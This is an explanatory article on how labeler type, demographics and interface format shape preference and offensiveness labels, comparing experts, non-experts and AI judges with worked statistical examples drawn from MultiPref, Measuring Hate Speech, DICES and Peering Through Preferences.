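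Multiplying κ by relevance keeps rare traits from dominating. In the Chatbot Arena sample, one response was more offensive than the other in only 70 of 10,000 pairs. Voters chose the more offensive response so often in those pairs that the trait's κ was 0.74, the highest of any trait, but its strength was only 0.005.

The fixed chance level matters especially for MultiPref. Researchers usually estimate chance agreement from how often each side picks the first or second response. But 77% of MultiPref's preference labels favor the response listed second in the file, while the trait annotator saw the responses in random order. The usual estimate would therefore count some of the real agreement as chance, shrinking the strength for conciseness from −0.29 to −0.06.

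Relevance differed between PRISM and Chatbot Arena. In a matched design, however, all labelers judge the same pairs, so the trait annotations are the same for each labeler and differences in strength come from the labelers' choices.

### A shared direction and different magnitudes

Each pair has two expert labels and two non-expert labels. Findeis and colleagues split each kind into two sets, with one label for every pair in each set. The table shows the five traits, out of 40, on which the labelers differed most.

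| The response... | Experts, set 1 | Experts, set 2 | Non-experts, set 1 | Non-experts, set 2 | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| uses more formal language | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| is more concise | −0.26 | −0.27 | −0.31 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| uses more bold and italics | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

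All the labelers favored verbose, structured and formal responses and differed only in how strongly. The differences look even smaller as win rates. Using the relevance of each trait, the more verbose response won about 66% of the time with experts, 69% with non-experts and 70% with GPT-4-Turbo. The better-structured response won about 74%, 77% and 81% of the time. These are also the widest gaps the researchers found among 40 traits, so they need a statistical correction for having been picked from so many.

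Two sets from the same type of human labeler never differed by more than 0.02, while experts and non-experts differed by 0.05 to 0.07 on verbosity, so the gap is larger than the variation from dividing up the labels. But the two expert sets probably contain many of the same people, so their closeness doesn't show that a new group of experts would give the same result.

### The gain from pairing

The published confidence intervals treat each column separately. Comparing two labelers pair by pair would be more precise, because only the shared pairs on which they disagree can show which of them likes long responses more.

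Suppose labelers A and B judge the same 1,000 pairs. A picks the longer response in 620 and B in 580.

| | B chose the longer | B chose the shorter |
|---|---|---|
| A chose the longer | 500 | 120 |
| A chose the shorter | 80 | 300 |

They disagree on 200 pairs. If neither had a stronger taste for length, each would be equally likely to be the one who chose the longer response. McNemar's test asks whether the split is more uneven than chance would produce:

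z = (120 − 80) / √(120 + 80) = 2.83

A value this far from zero would arise by chance about once in 200 tries. A test that treats the labels as coming from two unrelated sets of pairs compares the same rates, 62% and 58%, but divides by a larger standard error:

z = 0.04 / √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) = 1.83

Chance would produce this about 7% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold. The unpaired test has to allow for the possibility that A happened to get pairs with better long responses, which can't happen when the labelers judge the same pairs. With separate pairs, each labeler would have to judge 2,400 pairs to reach a z of 2.83.

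The gain depends on how much the labelers agree. If A and B had the same overall rates but chose independently, they would disagree on about 481 pairs, and the paired test would do no better than the unpaired one. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref's annotators, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so pairing would save fewer labels there than in this example.

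McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but MultiPref has about two pairs per prompt, and its annotators gave an average of about 184 labels each. A few annotators who strongly prefer longer responses could therefore shift a whole group's rate. Recomputing the gap on random samples of annotators, keeping each person's labels together, would account for this.

### Simple rules or noisy labels

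Findeis and colleagues suggest that this ordering may arise because AI judges follow simpler heuristics than people, such as choosing the longer answer, and non-experts follow simpler ones than experts. This is plausible. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) argues that annotators take shortcuts, relying on superficial properties such as fluency because checking facts takes more effort. Experts can spot factual errors without looking them up, so they have less need for shortcuts.

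Careless or uncertain labeling would also lower strength. If a labeler answers at random on a share ε of pairs, then:

observed κ = (1 − ε) × κ without the random answers

Random answers therefore shrink the strength of every trait by the same factor, which gives a rough test. The table shows the ratios between the average strengths for different types of labeler.

| Trait | Experts ÷ non-experts | Non-experts ÷ GPT-4-Turbo |
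|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Conciseness | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Structured formatting | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Formal language | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Bold and italics | 0.94 | 0.79 |

The first column is close to constant, given the rounding and the margins of error. Experts look much like non-experts with about 15% more random answers. The second column varies because GPT-4-Turbo weighed length about as heavily as non-experts did but gave more weight to formality and bold text. Greater consistency may contribute to that pattern but can't explain it alone. In a study of paper reviews, *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) estimated that a GPT model's noise was nearly a quarter of the human reviewers', while a Llama model's was about the same as theirs.

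The near-constant first column doesn't prove that experts are careless. An expert who decides some pairs on accuracy would show the same uniform shrinkage if accuracy in those pairs is unrelated to length or formatting. These cases are hard to distinguish by strength because the trait annotator judges accuracy poorly. It agreed with human annotators on which response was more factually correct in only 64% of the cases that both considered relevant.

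Zhang and colleagues argue that noise is not the main source of disagreement in MultiPref. Annotators took opposite sides on about 39% of pairs, excluding cases in which everyone was neutral or had only a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and attributed most of the disagreements to reasonable differences. They judged verbosity to be a factor in 38% and errors in the responses to be a factor in 14%. But they inferred these reasons from the texts and didn't ask the annotators. A single person might also change their mind about a pair on which reasonable people could differ.

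Asking the same people about the same pairs again would show how much of the gap between experts and non-experts is noise. Suppose each answer has an independent chance of being random, and non-experts repeat 90% of their choices. For noise alone to shrink the experts' strengths to 0.84 of the non-experts', experts would have to repeat only 78% of theirs. If experts were as consistent as non-experts, the gap would have to come from something else, such as differences in what the two groups look for in a response.

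Ties are another possible cause, because κ counts only the pairs on which a labeler chose a side. In an invented example, experts and non-experts both prefer the longer response in 70% of 750 clear pairs and are evenly split on 250 close ones. Experts always pick a side, while non-experts call every close pair a tie. The longer response then wins 65% of the experts' choices and 70% of the non-experts'. This gap is wider than MultiPref's, yet the two groups have the same preferences and differ only because dropping ties removes the close pairs from the non-experts' data. Ties made up 26% of the MultiPref data that Kaufmann and colleagues kept after filtering by length, so this could matter. Restricting the comparison to pairs on which every labeler chose a side would show how much ties affect the result.

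### A language model measuring a language model

The AI judge's strengths may also be higher because it shares errors with the trait annotator, which is another language model. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4-Turbo both treat a confident answer as formal when people wouldn't. The judge's choices would then match the annotator's answers more closely than people's choices do, even if the judge and people valued formality equally. Ordinary annotation errors lower the strengths of all labelers, but errors that the AI judge shares lower its strengths less.

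Findeis and colleagues checked the trait annotator against two of the researchers, who labeled 101 Chatbot Arena pairs for ten traits without seeing its answers. When the annotator and the combined human labels both treated a trait as relevant, they agreed on 95% of verbosity choices and 89% of formatting choices. The two researchers agreed with each other about as often, on 89% and 92% respectively. The annotator therefore measures length and formatting reasonably well, at least for Arena's prompts. The ten traits did not include formal language or bold text, where GPT-4-Turbo stood out most.

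The researchers also repeated the comparison of experts and non-experts on 1,000 pairs with GPT-4o-mini as the trait annotator. Verbosity had a strength of 0.23 for experts and 0.35 for non-experts, and non-experts had the higher strength on seven of the ten strongest traits. The gap between experts and non-experts therefore doesn't depend on Gemini. The test left out the AI judge, and GPT-4o-mini would have been a poor choice for studying it because OpenAI made both models.

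The choice of annotator can still matter a great deal. In the comparison of newer models, replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the annotator typically shifted the difference between two model families on a trait by around 0.1, and by as much as 0.54. The largest gap in the MultiPref table is 0.08. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the shifts concern the models that wrote the responses and the MultiPref gap concerns the labelers who judged them. Even so, a gap of a few hundredths between people and an AI judge needs to be checked with a second kind of measurement.

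For some traits a language model isn't necessary. A short program can count words and find bold text, and people can label formality on a few hundred pairs. The explanations then make different predictions:

| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts and AI judges follow simpler rules | Plant factual errors in some of the longer responses | They still choose the longer response more often than experts do |
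| Experts' labels are noisier | Ask the same people about the same pairs again | Experts change more of their answers |
| The groups use ties differently | Keep only the pairs on which everyone chose a side | The gap shrinks |
| The AI judge and trait annotator share a bias | Replace the annotator with word counts or people | GPT-4-Turbo's higher strengths fall toward the human ones |

The gap between experts and non-experts could come from noise, attention to accuracy, or both. GPT-4-Turbo's greater weight on formality could be a real preference, an effect of the measurement, or some of each.

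### Newer AI judges on pairs that people had labeled

Researchers can make a matched comparison cheaply by having an AI judge relabel an existing dataset. Early studies of how people and AI judges differ, such as *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), tested factors chosen in advance. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) instead used the sparse-autoencoder method of Movva and colleagues to find the factors. They had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, leaving out prompts with objectively correct answers.

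The AI judges agreed with the human labels about 70% of the time. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were less favorable than people to responses that fulfilled inappropriate or harmful requests, by about 6 points of win-rate change. Framing a situation in terms of personal growth and resilience, rather than emotions and empathy, made a response less likely to win with both people and the AI judges, but the drop was at least 7 points larger with the AI judges.

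In one result, all three AI judges favored responses that emphasized concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty, while people disfavored them. This reversal is stronger evidence of a labeler effect than anything in the MultiPref table, because random answers can weaken a preference but can't reverse it. However, the result comes from a set of features selected for their large gaps, and a language model again wrote the feature descriptions.

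Wedgwood and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 judge 10,418 pairs of Reddit comments giving academic and legal advice. It agreed with Reddit's votes only about 30% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, so its judgments were systematically opposed to the votes. On academic questions, people tended to prefer concise, informal comments, whereas GPT-5.1 preferred long, formal ones. On legal questions, people gave high ratings to bots' comments that pointed to outside resources, but GPT-5.1 strongly disfavored those comments.

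A result so far below chance could also come from a data error, which is worth ruling out first. Even if the figure is right, Reddit's readers and GPT-5.1 were doing different tasks with the same pairs. The readers may upvote a bot's notice because it is useful to the forum, whereas GPT-5.1 compared two comments as answers to a question.

Results on refusals depend on which pairs the researchers choose. Zhang and colleagues looked at MultiPref pairs in which one response complied, the other refused and people disagreed about which was better. An AI judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%, and called the rest ties. This is consistent with the finding that newer judges favor compliance less than people do, because a judge can prefer compliance in most contested pairs and still prefer it less often than people do across a whole dataset.

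The AI judge also named a winner about as often on MultiPref pairs that divided people (74%) as on pairs where people agreed (73%). A gap between an AI judge's preferences and people's may therefore come partly from pairs on which people have no common preference to compare with the judge's.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) examines how labelers rank conflicting principles, such as accuracy and reassurance in medical advice. On HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, the priorities of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed substantially from those in the human labels. Reward models trained on the human labels closely reproduced the human priorities, so using a model as a labeler doesn't always produce this gap.

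An AI judge can also serve as a control when human groups have labeled different datasets. If the same judge favors casual language on Chatbot Arena's pairs and disfavors it on PRISM's, as the human labelers did, the prompts and responses are enough to produce the reversal. If the judge shows no reversal, the labelers or their tasks become more likely causes. The control is imperfect because the judge may not react to prompts as people do, but it requires no new human labels.

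### What matching costs

MultiPref has four human labels per pair, two from experts and two from non-experts, or about 42,000 in total. Comparing the groups requires only one label from each, so the same number of labels could have covered about 21,000 pairs. The second label from each group is useful because it makes it possible to measure how much two sets of labels from the same group differ, but it halved the number of pairs covered.

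More labels on the same 5,323 prompts would make the estimate of the labeler effect more precise for those prompts, but would do little to show how large the effect is on other prompts. If experts and non-experts differ mainly on rare technical questions, a matched study with few such questions will find almost no difference.

Shared pairs can also be unnatural for the people judging them. MultiPref took its prompts from existing collections, including Chatbot Arena and two collections of users' conversations with chatbots, so its annotators judged answers to questions they hadn't asked. One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. An annotator has to guess how much detail that user wanted. Zhang and colleagues found that unclear prompts contributed to 20% of the disagreements they sampled.

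The guess may differ between groups. In another MultiPref prompt, someone who has just heard the phrase "Schrödinger's cat" asks for an explanation. A physicist doesn't need the explanation and must imagine what a beginner would find clear, while a non-expert can judge whether it is clear to them. A physicist who prefers the shorter explanation may be expressing a view about how to teach beginners rather than about the kind of answer they would want from a chatbot.

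## Offensive-language labels: group membership against item difficulty

In MultiPref, experts and non-experts labeled exactly the same pairs. In most datasets, each labeler sees only a small share of the items, and the items seen by different groups overlap only partly. Offensive-language researchers have worked with labels like these for years. They usually ask people how offensive or hateful a single comment is, so their results are only indirect evidence about which chatbot responses people prefer. But this task has the longest record of claims that demographic groups judge text differently and that language models' judgments are closer to those of some groups than others. Several of those claims have failed to replicate on other datasets.

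### Whose labels do language models match?

Studies disagree about which demographic group's labels a language model's labels most resemble. Two studies used POPQUORN, a dataset of offensiveness and politeness ratings. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2025) found the closest match with White people and women. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2025) found a closer match with White people than with Black people, but no closer match with women. A third study found that GPT-4 agreed most with Asian Americans about hate speech. A fourth, by Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), found no clear demographic pattern in GPT-4's safety ratings.

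These summaries come from *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2025), in which Alipour, Sen and colleagues combined five datasets to learn which patterns repeat. Three datasets concern offensiveness and two concern hate speech, and together they contain 219,359 labels from people of known gender and, in most cases, ethnicity. The researchers asked three language models from 2023 and 2024 the same questions. For each text, they averaged the labels from one group, such as Black labelers, then measured how closely a model's labels correlated with those averages. The table gives the correlations for GPT-4o mini.

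| Dataset | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | – | 0.72 | – | 0.80 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| NLPositionality | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| POPQUORN | 0.48 | 0.42 | – | 0.67 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

All three models correlated more strongly with White labelers than with Black labelers in all five datasets, though the gap for GPT-4o mini ranged from 0.05 to 0.25. No other pattern was consistent across the datasets. The models correlated slightly more strongly with women than with men in four datasets and slightly more strongly with men in the fifth. Asian labelers nearly tied with White labelers in NLPositionality, the source of the claim about Asian Americans, but had the lowest correlation of any group in Measuring Hate Speech. The study therefore weakens the claims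 about women and Asian Americans but supports the one about White and Black labelers.

Some of the Black–White gap may come from the number of labels in each average. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) reports that White people supplied 81% of the Measuring Hate Speech labels and Black people 9%, with about four labels per comment. The Black average for a comment is therefore often a single label, which makes it noisier than the White average, which usually includes several.

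Suppose the two groups have identical views, the model's labels would correlate at 0.60 with either group's true average, and that average accounts for 40% of the variance in single labels. With one label per text, the expected correlation is 0.60 × √0.40 = 0.38. Averaging three labels per text gives a reliability of 3 × 0.40 / (1 + 2 × 0.40) = 0.67, which raises the expected correlation to 0.60 × √0.67 = 0.49. This gap of 0.11 is larger than the actual gap in Measuring Hate Speech. Drawing the same number of labels per text from each group would remove the problem.

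### Difficulty, sensitivity and agreement

The researchers' second analysis avoids these averages by using individual labels. It asks whether a model gave exactly the same label as a person, which happened about 60% of the time. A first logistic regression predicted this from the labeler's gender and ethnicity and from the dataset. A second added three measures that might differ between groups:

- Difficulty is how evenly a text's labels spread across the possible answers.
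- Sensitivity is a labeler's rank among the people who labeled the same text, from least to most offended.
- Agreement is how close a labeler's answer is to the average for their own gender or ethnic group on that text.

The second regression also controlled for the offensiveness label, because language models may call texts offensive more readily than people do. Its pseudo-R², a measure of fit that is zero when a regression predicts nothing, was 0.213, compared with 0.015 for the first.

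The coefficients show where the improvement came from. If the chance of a match starts at 60%, it falls to about 21% for a text two standard deviations harder, rises to about 71% for a labeler two standard deviations more sensitive, and falls to about 57% when a Black labeler replaces a White one. A model's match with a given person therefore depends much more on the text's difficulty than on the person's ethnicity.

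The jump from 0.015 to 0.213 still overstates what the three measures explain. The offensiveness label, which isn't one of the three, had the largest coefficient. The measures also come from the same labels that the regression is fitted to. A labeler far from their group's average will tend to be far from the model too, whatever the reason, so some of the better fit is automatic. The first regression's 0.015 also includes differences between datasets, so gender and ethnicity explained less than that.

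A better fit also doesn't mean the added measures explain the gap between groups. If they did, the coefficient for Black labelers would shrink toward zero, but it moved further from zero, from −0.071 to −0.118. Some of that change may be an artifact, because adding strong predictors to a logistic regression tends to enlarge the other coefficients. The coefficient for Asian labelers shrank from −0.175 to −0.127, and the one for Hispanic labelers lost its statistical significance. Both regressions show fewer exact matches for women than for men, by less than one percentage point, even though the correlations favored women in most datasets. A gap that small can change direction with the measure of agreement.

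The study compares people with language models. Two groups could judge text differently and still match a model equally often, so the study's mixed results don't show whether the groups differ.

### A model for partly overlapping labels

To compare the groups directly, a researcher can model each label as a sum. For labeler j, who belongs to group g, and item i:

label = b(i) + a(j) + c(g) + h(g, i) + noise

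The item effect, b(i), is how offensive people in general find the text. The individual effect, a(j), is how much harsher or milder this labeler is than the rest of their group. The group effect, c(g), is how much harsher the group is across all items, and the interaction, h(g, i), is how much further the group departs from the others on this item. To keep the terms distinct, the individual effects average to zero within each group, and each group's interactions average to zero across items.

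Suppose a comment has an item effect of 3.0 on a five-point scale. One labeler is 0.5 harsher than her group, her group is 0.2 harsher than average, and the group is a further 0.6 harsher on this comment. Her expected label is 3.0 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 4.3.

The same model applies to preference labels, with a preference pair as the item and a label that records whether the labeler chose, say, the longer response. For yes-or-no labels like this, the logistic function, σ, converts the sum to a probability. On a scale where the terms add, the labeler effect between two groups over a set of pairs is the difference in their group effects plus the average difference in their interactions on those pairs.

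Statisticians call the item and labeler terms crossed, because each labeler judges many items and many labelers judge each item. Ordinary regression treats every label as independent, so 350 labels from one unusually strict person would count as 350 separate pieces of evidence about that person's group.

The model can separate group effects from item effects only if labelers overlap in the comments they judge. Suppose group A labels only comments 1 to 50, group B labels only comments 51 to 100, and B's labels average one point higher. B may be harsher, or its comments may be more offensive. Adding one point to the item effects of comments 51 to 100 and subtracting one from B's group effect leaves every predicted label unchanged, so more labels collected the same way can't separate the two explanations. If some labelers judge comments from both sets, the model can put all 100 comments on one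 scale. The overlap can be indirect. If one person labels comments 10 and 60 and another labels 60 and 90, comment 60 links 10 to 90.

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus has links of this kind. It contains 50,070 comments and 11,143 labelers, most of whom never judged the same comments. But 70 reference comments have more than 200 labels each, and the original measurement scale rests on them, as Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, explain. Their version of the model comes from Rasch measurement theory, a branch of psychometrics. The labelers answered ten questions about each comment, and for each question:

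log odds of one answer over the next lower one = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how extreme a comment must be before people agree with the question, α is the labeler's severity, and τ is the threshold between the two answers. A labeler with high severity is *less* likely to call something hateful. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, 2022) adjusts each labeler's estimated strictness for the hatefulness of the comments they rated, so a labeler doesn't look strict just because they happened to get vile comments.

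This formula has no interaction between groups and comments, and it assumes that a labeler is equally severe on every comment and question. Researchers in the Rasch tradition treat data that don't fit this assumption as a sign of a problem with the questions or the labelers. They investigate the misfit instead of adding terms to the formula until the data fit.

### Stricter overall, or stricter about certain texts

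One cause of misfit is differential item functioning, in which members of two groups respond differently to an item even when they have the same overall standing. Overall standing means ability on a school test and strictness in labeling offensive language. A comment functions differently for two groups if equally strict members of each label it differently.

In an invented example, two groups label equal numbers of three kinds of comment. Group A calls 40% of them offensive and group B calls 50% offensive, but this 10-point gap could arise in two ways:

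| Called offensive | Group A | Group B, if stricter overall | Group B, if it reads one kind differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Personal insults | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| References to racial violence | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| All comments | 40% | 50% | 50% |

A content filter could accommodate the stricter group by lowering its threshold for all content. But if the group is stricter only about racial violence, this would also remove profanity and insults that the group objects to no more than others do.

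A researcher can look for such items by fitting the model without the interaction, predicting each group's labels, and looking for consistent errors. The result depends on which items define overall strictness. If all three kinds of comment define it, the last column gives B a group effect of +10 points, with interactions of −10 for profanity, −10 for insults and +20 for racial violence. B would seem unusually tolerant of swearing, although it judges swearing just as A does. If only profanity and insults define strictness, B's group effect is zero and its interaction for racial violence is +30. Psychometricians call the reference items anchors, and choosing them means judging that the groups read those items alike. When labels only partly overlap, every comparison that depends on the linking comments also shifts if the groups read those comments differently.

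Sachdeva and Boudol faced this problem when they compared people with nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models answered the same ten questions about 5,990 comments. Scales fitted separately to people and models have no common zero, so the researchers aligned them on the sentiment question. The two scales ranked the comments similarly, with a correlation of 0.92. But relative to the other questions, the models required much more extreme comments than people did before they agreed that a comment was dehumanizing or called for violence or genocide, a difference that a single agreement score would have hidden.

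In the same corpus, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* that human labelers were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments aimed at their own racial identity. A difference in general strictness can't produce this interaction between group and item. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) allows for such an interaction by fitting a separate Rasch model to the texts about each of eight social groups, which gives each participant eight scores for their tendency to label texts as hateful.

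We can know that groups answer a set of questions differently without knowing why. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) reports that response patterns differ by age and personality, but adds that these patterns do not directly show how people's beliefs about hate speech differ.

### DICES and other evidence of group differences

DICES-350 doesn't need links because every labeler labeled the same 350 conversations. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the US to label conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They removed 19 people for careless work, which left 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial labelers. They counted a conversation as unsafe for a labeler who answered yes to any of the detailed safety questions about it.

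In one conversation, a person proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 36% of White labelers (9 of 25) and 70% of Black labelers (16 of 23) called this unsafe. Chance would produce a gap that wide in about four or five of 350 conversations, and the researchers picked this one as an illustration. The history of lynching makes a real difference between the groups more believable here than the numbers alone would.

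Homan and colleagues then fitted a crossed model to DICES-350 and a companion set of 990 conversations, with 252 labelers in total. Race by itself made little clear difference after controlling for gender, age and education, but combinations of race and gender made a clear difference. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were less likely than White labelers of either sex to rate one safe. Averaging across all women would partly cancel these differences. However, the samples were small, with 24 labelers of both sexes in the Asian category and 46 in the South Asian one.

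Combining the data also brings back the confounding that DICES-350 avoids. In the fullest model of all the data, factors shared by many labelers, such as race, age and the phase of data collection, accounted for about 30% of the variation, and phase was associated with the largest differences. The first two phases recruited people in India and the US to label the 990 conversations, while the third recruited only in the US and used the other 350. A difference between phases could therefore come from the labelers or from the conversations. Homan and colleagues describe a term that would let the effect of race vary between conversations, but their main models let it vary with how harmful experts rated the conversation.

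Even complete overlap can't make up for having few labelers. Suppose labelers' overall rates of "unsafe" labels have a standard deviation of 15 points within each group. The difference between the average rates of two groups of 24 then has a standard error of 15 × √(2/24) = 4.3 points, however many conversations they label. A study of this size would usually miss a real gap of 5 points. It has a better chance of detecting large differences on particular conversations, but testing hundreds of them creates false positives.

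In DICES, claims about within-group agreement, which Alipour and colleagues treat as a confounder, also depend on the choice of statistic. Latino labelers agreed with one another most by a standard measure of reliability, but White labelers agreed most by the share who gave the most popular answer. DICES also has a substantial non-demographic difference, between safety experts and ordinary labelers. In 30% of the conversations, the experts chose unsafe when most ordinary labelers chose safe, while the reverse happened in 4%. Because the experts also write the rating guidelines, this gap could come from their training as much as from their values.

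Other studies found differences tied to particular kinds of text. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, by Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 641 people rated 15 posts, and a smaller group rated about 600 more. According to Homan and colleagues, labelers' identities and beliefs were related to their ratings of anti-Black posts, but less so to their ratings of posts that were vulgar or written in African American English. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared African American and LGBTQ labelers with control groups and found that their ratings of comments differed in several cases.

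### Null results on demographics

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether demographics help to predict a person's labels. They combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and safety (DICES-350), with 147,648 labels from 2,614 people in total. They trained Llama 3 8B, an open language model from 2024, to predict each person's label from the text alone, the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or the text plus an arbitrary number identifying the person.

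When the test used new texts but labelers the model had seen in training, demographics improved the predictions a little and each labeler's identifying number improved them much more. When the test used new labelers, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. The earlier gain came mainly from labelers with a unique combination of traits. If only one labeler in the data was a Black woman over 60 with a college degree, for example, that description identified her as well as a number would, and the model could learn her personal habits from it.

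The failure to predict new people's labels could partly reflect the method. One language model may miss patterns that another would find, and DICES-350 offers only 104 people to learn from. But other work suggests that the effects are small. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Biester and colleagues, which found no relevant association between labelers' gender and their labels across several language tasks. They also cite a 2024 study by Hu and Collier, in which labelers' characteristics explained less than 10% of the variance in each of several datasets. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that their own result may arise more because demographics generally have a small effect than because language models can't learn it.

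As with topic choice in PRISM, group membership can explain little of the variance even when the groups really differ. If two equally large groups call a comment offensive 40% and 50% of the time, the average squared distance between the groups' rates and the overall rate is 0.05² = 0.0025. The total variance of the labels is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, so group membership explains 1% of it. A study could report this same result as a 10-point gap or as 1% of variance explained. Even the 34-point gap over the lynching conversation would explain about 12% of the variance if the groups were equally large.

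Separating the group effect from the interaction also narrows the conflict. Many positive results concern texts closely related to the labelers' identity, such as anti-Black posts or comments aimed at their race, while many null results average over texts chosen for other reasons, so differences on a few subjects have little effect on the average. The results are therefore consistent with small group differences in general strictness and larger ones on particular subjects, although researchers who choose a subject after seeing the labels can find such differences by chance.

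For preference data, this implies that "group A prefers cautious responses" is a riskier claim than "group A prefers cautious responses to questions about its own religion". The narrower claim requires overlap between groups on prompts about that religion, which a general sample of prompts may not provide.

### From a group average to a person

Inferring an individual's views from a group's average is an ecological fallacy, even when the average is correct and unconfounded. Someone using race to guess how each Black or White labeler judged the lynching conversation would guess "unsafe" for the 23 Black labelers and be wrong about 7 of them. They would guess the opposite for the 25 White labelers and be wrong about 9. That is 16 errors among 48 people, on a conversation picked to show a large difference. If the groups' rates of "unsafe" judgments were 40% and 50%, knowing a labeler's group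 would barely help in guessing that person's judgment.

In the model's terms, people within a group can differ from one another far more than the groups differ on average. The results of Orlikowski and colleagues suggest the same, since an arbitrary ID for each person predicted their labels much better than four demographic traits did. However, some of each person's apparent difference from the group will be noise.

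The error has practical consequences for chatbots. Suppose 55% of one country's labelers prefer a blunt response and 45% of another's do, so a developer makes the default tone blunt in the first country and gentle in the second. Each default will suit only 55% of that country's users. If the countries have equally many users, a single tone for both would suit 50% overall, so knowing the country improves the match by only 5 percentage points. Asking each user which tone they prefer could improve it much more.

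A group average is still useful for questions about groups. A company that wants to know whether its safety rules allow replies that Black users find threatening needs to know how often Black labelers find replies threatening, even though it can't predict any one person's view from that rate. It also needs to know how much views vary within the group, because an average of 50% could come from people who are all undecided or from two halves that firmly disagree.

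## Ratings, rankings and repeated questions: differences made by the interface

A developer who wants to know which tone users prefer can ask them to score each reply separately or to choose between two replies, with or without the option of a tie. The format can change users' answers even when the replies stay the same.

### The same responses, rated and ranked

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) ran an early test of this in *Peering Through Preferences*. They collected both ratings and rankings of the same responses, which came from Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot. For ratings, a labeler scored one response at a time from 1 to 7. For rankings, a labeler saw two responses to the same prompt and chose the better one or called them equal. The labelers were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and GPT-3.5-Turbo served as the AI judge. The researchers then converted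 the ratings into rankings, so that a response scored 5 beat one scored 4 and equal scores made a tie.

| Ratings compared with rankings | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (about 42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two methods disagreed on 59% of pairs for people and 58% for the AI judge, but most of these disagreements involved a tie. When both methods produced a winner, the winners matched in 66% of cases for people and 62% for the AI judge, compared with 50% expected by chance.

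The human figure also includes ordinary disagreement between people, because 13 workers gave the ratings and 13 others gave the rankings. Bansal and colleagues separately measured how well one worker's rankings matched the majority ranking of three others, giving half credit when only one of the two verdicts was a tie, and found a score of 62.7%. Scoring the table the same way gives 40.6% + 45.0%/2 = 63.1% for ratings against rankings, so verdicts from different methods matched about as well as verdicts from different people using one method. Much of the 59% would therefore have appeared without any change of method, although the method probably had some effect, because each verdict in the table combines three workers and should be steadier than one worker's.

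GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both the ratings and the rankings, so a change of labeler can't explain the 58% disagreement between them. Different definitions of a tie can explain part of it. For rankings, the researchers made the model choose a winner twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and recorded "equal" if its choice changed, which happened in 47.1% of pairs. For ratings, a tie meant that two responses had received the same score, often a 5 or a 6.

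The workers' explanations don't reveal a consistent difference in taste between raters and rankers. In one case the researchers describe, rankers favored a dense response that raters had penalized. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which raters favored density and rankers cared more about accuracy.

The choice between ratings and rankings changed the result of an evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on the AI judge's ratings and another on its rankings. Alpaca-7B wrote 64 responses to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. People then compared the selected responses with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many points selection by each reward model added to Alpaca-7B's win rate.

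| Reward model trained on | Gain when people ranked | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Rankings | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

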